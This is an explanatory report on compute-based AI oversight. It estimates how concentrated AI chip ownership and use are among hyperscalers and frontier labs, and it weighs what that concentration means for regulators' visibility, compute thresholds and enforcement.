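# Concentrated AI Chip Buying and Compute-Based AI Oversight

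## What is compute-based oversight, and why does it matter who buys the chips?

Compute-based oversight means using information about AI chips, or control over them, to see how companies develop and run AI and to set conditions on what they do. "Compute" is short for computing power. A government might require companies to report their largest data centers, or cloud companies to identify any customer renting ten thousand of their processors. Officials work through the hardware because it is far easier to find and withhold than the software that runs on it.

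Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers) own most of the world's AI chips. In principle, a government could oversee most advanced AI through these few firms. But some of them do more than own chips. Google, for example, designs its own chips, puts them in its own data centers and trains its own models on them. When one company does all of this, outsiders have fewer points at which they can observe its work.

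### Why advanced AI needs so many chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models use, mostly multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs, which began as graphics chips, are the best known, and Google has its own, called TPUs. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior.

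*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. One A100 running at its rated top speed would need about fifty thousand years to perform that many. A hundred thousand A100s would need about six months, and longer in practice because real training runs don't reach the rated speed.

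Better chips help, but not enough. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the GPU performance that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They kept paying because of what researchers call scaling laws: a model's error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and model size go up. The chips in a large run also have to exchange results constantly, so developers have mostly put them close together, in one building or on one campus. (Training spread over many distant sites would weaken much of what follows.)

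Running a finished model takes much less compute than training it, and a single copy may need a few dozen chips or fewer. But a lab with many users has to run many copies. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that serving them took roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute, with research and training taking the rest. A lab with that many users would still need a very large number of chips if it stopped training.

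### Four properties and three uses

Most later work on governing AI through compute frames the idea as a paper by Sastry and 18 colleagues did. They credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to highlight the role of compute. The paper compares compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy for almost nothing once it is public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled people have civil liberties that limit how far a government can control them, and there is no good unit for measuring talent. Chips have four properties that make them easier to govern.

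AI data centers are detectable, mainly because of their scale. The paper's example was an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which drew more than 25 megawatts. By late 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2 in Memphis, drew 1,246 megawatts, about fifty times as much. An owner could conceivably build a site that size underground, but it would be expensive. The more serious limit is that finding a data center doesn't show which models are inside it.

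AI chips are excludable because whoever holds one controls the network connection that carries its instructions and can cut its power. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to everyone else, unlike a published algorithm, which many people can use at once.

Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their rated speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, since at several steps of production only one or a few companies can do the work.

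Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from these properties. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Reporting requirements help with this, and an international chip registry would too. *Allocation* means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidizing university researchers or by holding a large public reserve to speed up or slow down AI progress. *Enforcement* means responding to broken rules. The responses range from cutting off a violator's access to compute to more speculative mechanisms, such as a "start switch" for risky training runs that several parties would have to turn together. Some proposals are much closer to ready than others, and Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which are desirable. Visibility has some priority, though, because a regulator can't penalize a violation it doesn't know about.

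Most product regulation applies to the finished product, but advocates of compute-based oversight start with the chips because a finished model is too easy to move. Someone who steals or downloads the weights (the trained parameters) can run a copy on modest hardware, and no regulator will find every copy. During training, the same model uses thousands of chips in a known place.

There are real objections to compute-based oversight. Some of the nineteen authors who proposed it worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of them, including Heim and Anderljung, calls suspicion on that score "healthy". The summary also concedes that controlling compute is a poor way to oversee small specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Developers also need less compute each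 year to reach a given level of ability. If the danger lies in whatever model is most capable at the time, oversight through chips can still work well for as long as the leaders keep outspending everyone else. If it lies at some fixed level of ability, such oversight will eventually miss the people who reach that level, because they will need too little compute to be noticed. Finally, the summary warns that officials or companies could abuse the power to control compute on the public's behalf.

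### Counting chips and setting thresholds

A bare count of chips is misleading because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so the common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for one Nvidia H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is rough because it ignores differences in memory and networking. It also measures the chips' peak capacity, not how anyone used them.

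H100-equivalents measure speed, but laws about AI models more often use the total number of operations used to train a model. A training-compute threshold is a total above which legal duties apply, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26.

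No one considers training compute a good measure of a model's danger, but it is practical to use. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and that a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends it in similarly modest terms. One known weakness is that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more compute in training would have.

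Compute thresholds also become outdated as more companies can buy enough chips to reach them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok 4 has since used five times that many. Ten thousand H100s running at peak 8-bit speed would reach the threshold in about eight weeks, so a company well below hyperscaler size could cross it. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, it will cover more firms, and regulators will gradually lose the convenience of overseeing only a few.

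### Few makers and few buyers

The AI chip industry is concentrated both among the companies that make the chips and among those that buy them. People often treat these as one fact, and Sastry and colleagues also blur them a little when they list cloud companies as one more narrow link in the supply chain.

Few companies can make AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, as Gizmodo notes, citing Bloomberg. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, essentially controls the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Three firms make the memory. Among chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of that packaging and memory in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies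 that design their own chips still face these bottlenecks. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* describes the newest accelerators from all four designers moving to the same TSMC process in 2026.

Because only a few companies make AI chips, regulators can exert some control over the chips when they are made. Governments can learn roughly how many exist and decide which countries may buy them. But this control is blunt, because a ban on sales to a country affects its hospitals as well as its weapons laboratories, and a maker may know little about what happens to a chip after it is sold. The United States also needs cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands to exercise this control. The arrangement is not permanent either, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the political window it opens "will not remain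 open indefinitely".

Few companies buy AI chips in bulk. The five hyperscalers held about 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. A buyer keeps its chips for years, and if it rents them out, it knows who is paying and can cut off a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could therefore secure models against theft, keep records of use, verify what customers report and, in some cases, enforce rules. It compares this role to banks' duty to know their customers, and notes that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can take deposits.

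Chip production could be concentrated without chip buying being concentrated, and the reverse is also possible. If TSMC still made nearly every advanced chip but sold them to ten thousand owners of similar size, export officials could still limit the total going abroad, but anyone who wanted to know how the chips were being used would have to ask ten thousand owners. If fifty factories instead supplied the same five buyers, controlling supply would be very hard, but asking about use would be about as easy as it is today. Concentrated buying therefore matters more than concentrated production for overseeing what AI developers do.

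### Owner, operator and user

The firm that buys a chip may not be the one that uses it, so three roles need separate names. The owner holds the chips, the operator runs the data center, and the user is the firm whose programs run on the chips.

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, different companies fill these roles. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the site (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle leased it for 15 years (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and filled it with Nvidia chips, which OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips but not as the operator of the facility. The operator is presumably Crusoe. By November 2026 the campus held about 1,019,000 H100e, enough at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations in about 14 hours. A government that wanted to know about a training run there could ask OpenAI and check the answer against Oracle's records. Each of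 these firms is a possible counterparty, meaning a firm that a government must deal with to reach a given stock of chips.

Google's data center in Bristow, Virginia, is smaller, at about 210,000 H100e, and the chain of companies is much shorter. Epoch AI's *Google Bristow* lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind, its AI lab, as the user. Google also runs the site and designed the chips. A government would have only Google to deal with, and no outside landlord or customer whose records it could compare with Google's.

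A company can be both open and closed in this sense. Google rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic, and divides the rest of its fleet between DeepMind and products such as search and advertising. It can therefore hold useful records of its customers' computing while being the only source of evidence about its own. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a large company should not be able to escape the rules by labeling its own use "internal provisions". A legislature can easily write that into law, but compliance is harder to check when the firm under scrutiny also keeps the records.

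When only a few companies buy AI chips, a government has few companies to deal with. But if those companies also develop AI, there may be no independent company between the government and the developers. Does having so few buyers make oversight workable, and how much does this integration reduce that advantage?

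## How concentrated is the ownership and use of AI chips?

The best public estimates of who owns and who uses the world's AI chips come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on chip owners and AI developers. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. The five labs with the most compute probably use less than half of the total, and some of them own almost no chips.

### The owners

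Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An earlier Epoch AI post gave lower figures, with the share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds. Double counting explains most of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, the researchers had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle and in the catch-all category "Other". In April 2026 they removed the duplicates, which came to about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. With the duplicates included, the 71% share would have been about 68%.

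By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e in total. The published series stops there because the data for early 2026 was not yet final when Epoch AI calculated the shares.

| Holder, end of 2025 | Compute (million H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 | 34% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
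| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 | 5% |
| Other | about 3.4 | 17% |

The fleet sizes for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and those for CoreWeave and xAI from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is what remains of the hyperscalers' 71% after subtracting Google and Meta, and "Other" is what remains of the total, so both are rough. Microsoft probably has the largest part of the three companies' combined 6.9 million, since it accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, against about 9% for Amazon and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

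Seven American companies (the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) have about 78% of the compute. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of its "Other" category, but its *FAQ* suggests that neoclouds are the most important group in it. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the larger neoclouds, and there are dozens more. Some companies also buy chips for their own models, as do scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

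About 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support to build national computing capacity. Companies, many of them neoclouds, seem to own most of the chips in these projects, rather than governments.

CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 hold less than 850,000 H100e, or about a quarter of "Other". The rest must belong to very small clouds, firms in Asia and elsewhere, or buyers that nobody has listed.

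Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world's compute through official channels, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is less than each of the top American hyperscalers owns, and the share has been falling even though Chinese companies' total compute is growing. Nvidia chips account for about 400,000 H100 equivalents of that total, so Huawei must have supplied most of the remaining 600,000 or so. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute after tighter US rules interrupted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

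The Chinese total leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, as well as smuggled chips, which could add 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI also treats all Chinese buyers as one group, so its data don't show whether a few companies own most of China's chips or ownership is spread across hundreds.

### How Epoch AI estimates the fleets

Chip owners seldom publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses each chipmaker's revenue and estimated prices to calculate how many chips the company sold, then divides them among the buyers. This division is easy for the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, because through 2025 Epoch AI assigns all of them to the company that designed them. It is harder for Nvidia's chips, which make up roughly two-thirds of the world's stock, because Nvidia has many customers.

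Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but in earnings reports for much of 2025, its executives attributed about half of data center revenue to large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Financial analysts estimate individual companies' shares, and put Microsoft, for example, at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data center products brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, and Microsoft presumably buys few gaming cards, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue would be about 21%.

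Epoch AI then compares these shares with the buyers' capital expenditure (capex), which is what they spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta bought about 11% of Nvidia's data center products in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capex than in 2024, even though Meta was rushing to build AI data centers. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the 2025 share to about 13%.

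Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is slightly larger than their share of chip revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get about 3 to 6% more chips, and Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of their fleets upward accordingly.

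Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives them ranges and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input and calculates the fleet sizes. Epoch AI uses the median result as its headline figure and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the error range. For Google's fleet, that range is about 4.3 million to 5.9 million H100e.

The estimate for CoreWeave is much more precise, because the company is publicly listed and reports its electrical capacity. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts for each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment. Epoch AI used similar figures for newer chips to convert the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 into a number of GPUs. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue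 was $5.1 billion.

Without that kind of disclosure, estimates can be far off. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of volumes that Amazon had disclosed, according to a separate *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the revision removed about 700,000 H100e, more than xAI's fleet.

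### What the ownership figures miss

Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which it believes provide the large majority of AI compute. It acknowledges that it leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so including them would raise the hyperscalers' 71% share a little. Including the smaller chipmakers would presumably lower it.

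Smuggling probably makes little difference to the 71% figure. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came through server makers and smaller cloud companies, mostly in Asia, and that none came from the hyperscalers' purchases. The total therefore already included those chips, and identifying them only moves them from "Other" to China.

The lag between sale and installation has a bigger effect on the size of the fleets. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, but only about 12 million if it is two. The shares would stay the same if the lag were equal for every owner,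 but nobody has good data on that. The figures exclude Nvidia's unsold stock, which was part of an inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely, assigning chips to the company that seems to control them without applying a legal test. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI credits the whole site to xAI. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will raise the same problem. Control is arguably the right thing to measure for oversight, but an official serving a legal notice would still have to find out which company or joint venture holds title to the chips. The data also doesn't show which country the chips are in, and American hyperscalers often build abroad.

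### The users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American labs had at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models.

| Lab | Median estimate (million H100e) | Main owners of the chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity |
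| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google | Google's fleet and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon, Google | An OpenAI memo putting Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Meta | Meta's fleet and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | SpaceX | Capacity of two campuses near Memphis |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly solid. Epoch AI converted the disclosed power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. It also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first result. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor writing to investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. It also assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which do less work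 per watt than Nvidia's newer ones.

Epoch AI had to estimate how Google divides up its own chips to work out Google DeepMind's share. It starts with 5.0 million H100e and assumes that 69% were installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's very rough guess is that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half, for 46% overall, or 1.58 million H100e. The estimate for Meta's lab depends on a similar guess that the lab gets about half of Meta's running chips, while the systems that recommend posts and advertisements get the rest. The error ranges for these two labs are the widest of the five, and DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

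The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If the lag was one quarter, that is 38% of the 16 million that were running. With a longer lag, the labs' share would be closer to half. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting all of that compute might add another 5% of the world total.

Much of the remaining compute probably runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and openly released models. Some of it may belong to labs that the estimates leave out. Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only the largest American developers, so Chinese labs are missing, and little is known about how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give to their own AI teams. Still, owning many chips is poor evidence that a company is training a frontier model. If a government required reports from every large owner, much of the information it received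 would be about other uses, such as advertising.

### Which way concentration is moving

The hyperscalers' share rose through 2025, but the 71% figure is quickly becoming out of date. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, buyers would have added about 33 million more, and the stock used to calculate the 71% would now be well under half of the total.

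The hyperscalers' current share therefore depends mostly on who bought the 2026 chips. By this rough arithmetic, if the hyperscalers bought 60%, their share would already be back to about 64%, close to its early 2024 level. If they bought 75%, it would be 73 or 74%, slightly higher than before.

Nvidia's sales point toward the lower figure. For the quarter ending in October 2026, NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives $60.1 billion of that to hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to the second group had nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers had grown by about 70%. The shift may be slowing, however. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward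 Its Rivals*, calculates that the non-hyperscale share slipped to 44.1% from a peak of 45.3% the quarter before, as Nvidia tightened its financing terms for neoclouds. (Nvidia's hyperscale category may also be broader than Epoch AI's five companies.)

But Nvidia's sales understate what the hyperscalers are acquiring. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue equaled 26.8% of that spending, down from a peak of 33.2% three quarters before. Part of the money went to the hyperscalers' own chips. By Epoch AI's count, TPU shipments by Broadcom, Google's design partner, reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter and equal to a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers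 had sold by the end of 2025.

Google no longer gets all of those TPUs. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for them with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips, which would equal some 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's entire estimated supply at the end of 2025. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the labs "are becoming hyperscalers". If Anthropic receives everything it ordered, it will be among the largest owners of AI chips.

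SpaceX has gone from using its chips to renting them out. xAI built the Colossus sites for its own models, but in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs for $920 million a month from October, even though Google is the world's largest owner of AI chips and SpaceX trains competing models. An oversight system that classified firms as owners or users only once would soon be out of date.

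The trend toward concentration is clearer in use than in ownership. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's running compute. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Anthropic's compute spending fits this pattern so far. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it is growing faster than OpenAI's, which is tripling annually.

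Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects an even faster change. He forecasts that the two labs will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, as the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Epoch AI is more cautious about how long the trend can last. The labs have outgrown the industry partly because others held so much of the compute. Once the labs have absorbed most of it, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers and data center builders do, and the industry's capex was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

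China's stock of AI chips is growing separately. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center processors in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, so growth there through official channels will have to come largely from Huawei. Huawei's chips are still a small part of the world's compute. But because Huawei is Chinese and sells them almost entirely to Chinese buyers, the US government can't learn about their use by questioning American chipmakers or cloud companies.

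## Why would having few buyers make oversight easier?

Outside China, most of the world's AI compute belongs to companies that the US government can order to answer questions. The case for overseeing AI through those companies is roughly that frontier AI takes an enormous number of chips, and only a few companies have that many. Those companies are easy to identify, have a lot to lose, and can't easily move out of reach of the law. A government could therefore learn about most dangerous AI development by requiring a handful of firms to report to it.

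Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international oversight can concentrate on five to ten companies, and expects each company capable of frontier training runs to start only one or two a year. That would mean at most 20 notifications a year, few enough for a small office to read each one properly.

### Do the premises hold?

The leading models probably need large fleets of chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips per project. But developers slightly behind the leaders need far fewer. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both were near the frontier in 2025. Grok 4 took about a hundred times as many. Belfield concedes that compute-based oversight would be much less attractive if scaling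 laws failed, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers learned to train models across many distant sites.

Ownership of these fleets is certainly concentrated, since five firms have 71% of the compute. It is more concentrated than the chips' locations are. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July 2026 the 60 or so largest sites in Epoch AI's data, including some under construction, had capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed compute. An inspector who toured all of them would see roughly a quarter of the total, while an official who wrote to five companies could ask about nearly three-quarters. (The list of sites is incomplete, so the real gap is probably smaller.)

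Some governments can enforce their laws against the owners more easily than others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. A European regulator can threaten to shut Google out of the European market, but it can't send inspectors to Virginia. The US government can threaten to restrict access to its own market and can also send inspectors, and the five hyperscalers are publicly listed companies with plenty of assets to pay fines.

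When a regulator deals with only a few companies, each one also has more power. The regulator loses sight of 0.01% of the chips if one of ten thousand equal owners refuses to cooperate, but a quarter of them if Google refuses. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. A regulator may therefore find it very hard to punish one of five such firms, even if all five are easy to contact.

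The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which assumes that overseeing most of the compute means overseeing most of the risk. The 71% figure is too low for the well-known American labs, because the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX own nearly all the chips that the five largest labs use. Those seven owners could report on almost all of the labs' computing. But a developer who wants to avoid oversight will look for chips elsewhere, so a regulator could notice far fewer than 71% of such developers.

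Some harmful uses of AI also need very little compute. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. No plausible reporting requirement for chip owners would cover a job that small.

### How much compute would a regulator see?

Suppose a regulator could learn everything about the chip fleets of the firms it deals with, and nothing about anyone else's. According to the latest ownership estimates, the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Microsoft had roughly 3.5 million and Amazon roughly 2.5 million. The last column of the table shows how many large training runs, each using 10^26 operations over 90 days, the chips outside the regulator's view could support at once if all of them were available.

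| Firms reporting | H100e covered | Share of total | H100e outside | Runs possible outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 15.0 million | about 460 |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | 11.0 million | 55% | 9.0 million | about 280 |
| All five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% | 5.8 million | about 180 |
| The five plus CoreWeave and xAI | 15.6 million | 78% | 4.4 million | about 135 |

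A regulator gains the most coverage from the first few firms it oversees. Going from one firm to three adds 6 million H100e, while going from five to seven adds only 1.4 million. But the sixth and seventh firms both have fleets large enough for frontier training, so a regulator would be foolish to leave them out to keep the list short.

The number of runs depends on how many chips each one takes, which is a short calculation. If a run needs *C* operations, and each chip has a peak speed *p*, a utilization *u* (the fraction of peak speed it achieves in practice) and a running time *t*, the number of chips is

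N = C / (p × u × t).

Epoch AI lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise, it is half as fast, at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 4.0 × 10^14 at 40% utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, and completing 10^26 takes about 32,500 H100s. A developer who did all the arithmetic in 8 bits at the same utilization would need only about 16,000, which would double every figure in the last column of the table.

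One run takes about 0.16% of the world's compute. A regulator would therefore have to cover more than 99.8% of the total to leave too few chips unmonitored for a single run, and no small group of firms holds close to that share. Raising the threshold would only partly solve this. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, would take about 162,000 H100s for 90 days, and the 5.8 million H100e outside the five hyperscalers could still support about 35 runs of that size.

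Some of these chips weren't yet running at the end of 2025. If only 12 to 16 million were, and the shares were the same, the number of possible runs would fall from 180 to between about 110 and 140. But the stock has grown a lot since then. Liang's figures imply a total of roughly 44 million H100e by July 2026, though the trend in chip sales suggests somewhat less. If the five hyperscalers still had 71% of 44 million, a regulator overseeing only them would miss nearly 13 million, more than twice as many as at the end of 2025 and enough for about 400 runs.

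### Could anyone gather the remaining chips?

All of this assumes that someone can use 32,500 of the remaining chips to train one model. That is often impossible, because the chips in a training run usually have to be close together. A university with 500 H100s would need to persuade 64 others like it to pause their own work for three months, and then train one model across 65 campuses.

Of the 5.8 million, CoreWeave and xAI together have 1.4 million and could clearly manage a large run. Chinese companies have about 1 million, and smaller clouds and other buyers have the remaining 3.4 million. The 15 American and European neoclouds next in size after CoreWeave probably average fewer than 57,000 H100e each. To host a large run, a neocloud of that average size would need to have more than half its chips in one place and give them all to a single customer. A few could do this, but it would be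 hard to hide from their other customers. Most of the smaller owners couldn't do it at all.

The number of large runs possible outside the five firms is thus well below 180, but probably well above zero. Nobody can be much more exact without knowing how the smaller owners' chips are divided. If the 3.4 million H100e were in blocks of 50,000, 68 owners could each carry out a run alone, but none could if the blocks were 1,000.

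Clusters of the required size are also becoming more common. In August 2024 the world's largest AI data center, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would have used about 40% of that site, but would use only about 3% of the Stargate campus in Abilene as of November 2026. Newer chips also make such a cluster easier to assemble, since about 14,000 of Google's TPUv7s can do the work of 32,500 H100s. As smaller firms acquire these clusters, more of the uncovered compute will be in blocks large enough for such a run.

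### Making chips conditional on cooperation

Reporting duties give a government information, but some researchers want to use the same concentration to compel cooperation. Belfield proposes that companies should be able to amass the newest AI chips only if they join a regulatory scheme. Members would notify the government before each frontier training run, report their large data centers, and share the results of their safety tests. Over time, they would also submit a structured argument that each run was safe enough to start, and regulators might eventually approve individual runs and releases. A company that refused to join could still work on smaller models, but it couldn't amass enough chips for frontier models.

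Belfield would extend this to countries through a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips.

The power to deny chips depends mainly on how few companies make them, because officials would have to stop the chipmakers from selling. Having few buyers makes the scheme easier to run, since there are fewer applicants to examine. But the penalty would work slowly, because a company keeps the chips it already has. Epoch AI finds that developers have kept using a leading chip for frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after its release. Still, the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If that pace continued, a company that could buy no more chips would see its share fall to a third of what it was within a year, and to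 a ninth within two. That would seriously threaten any firm that wanted to stay at the frontier. It is doubtful whether a government would do this to Google or Microsoft, whose services it uses every day.

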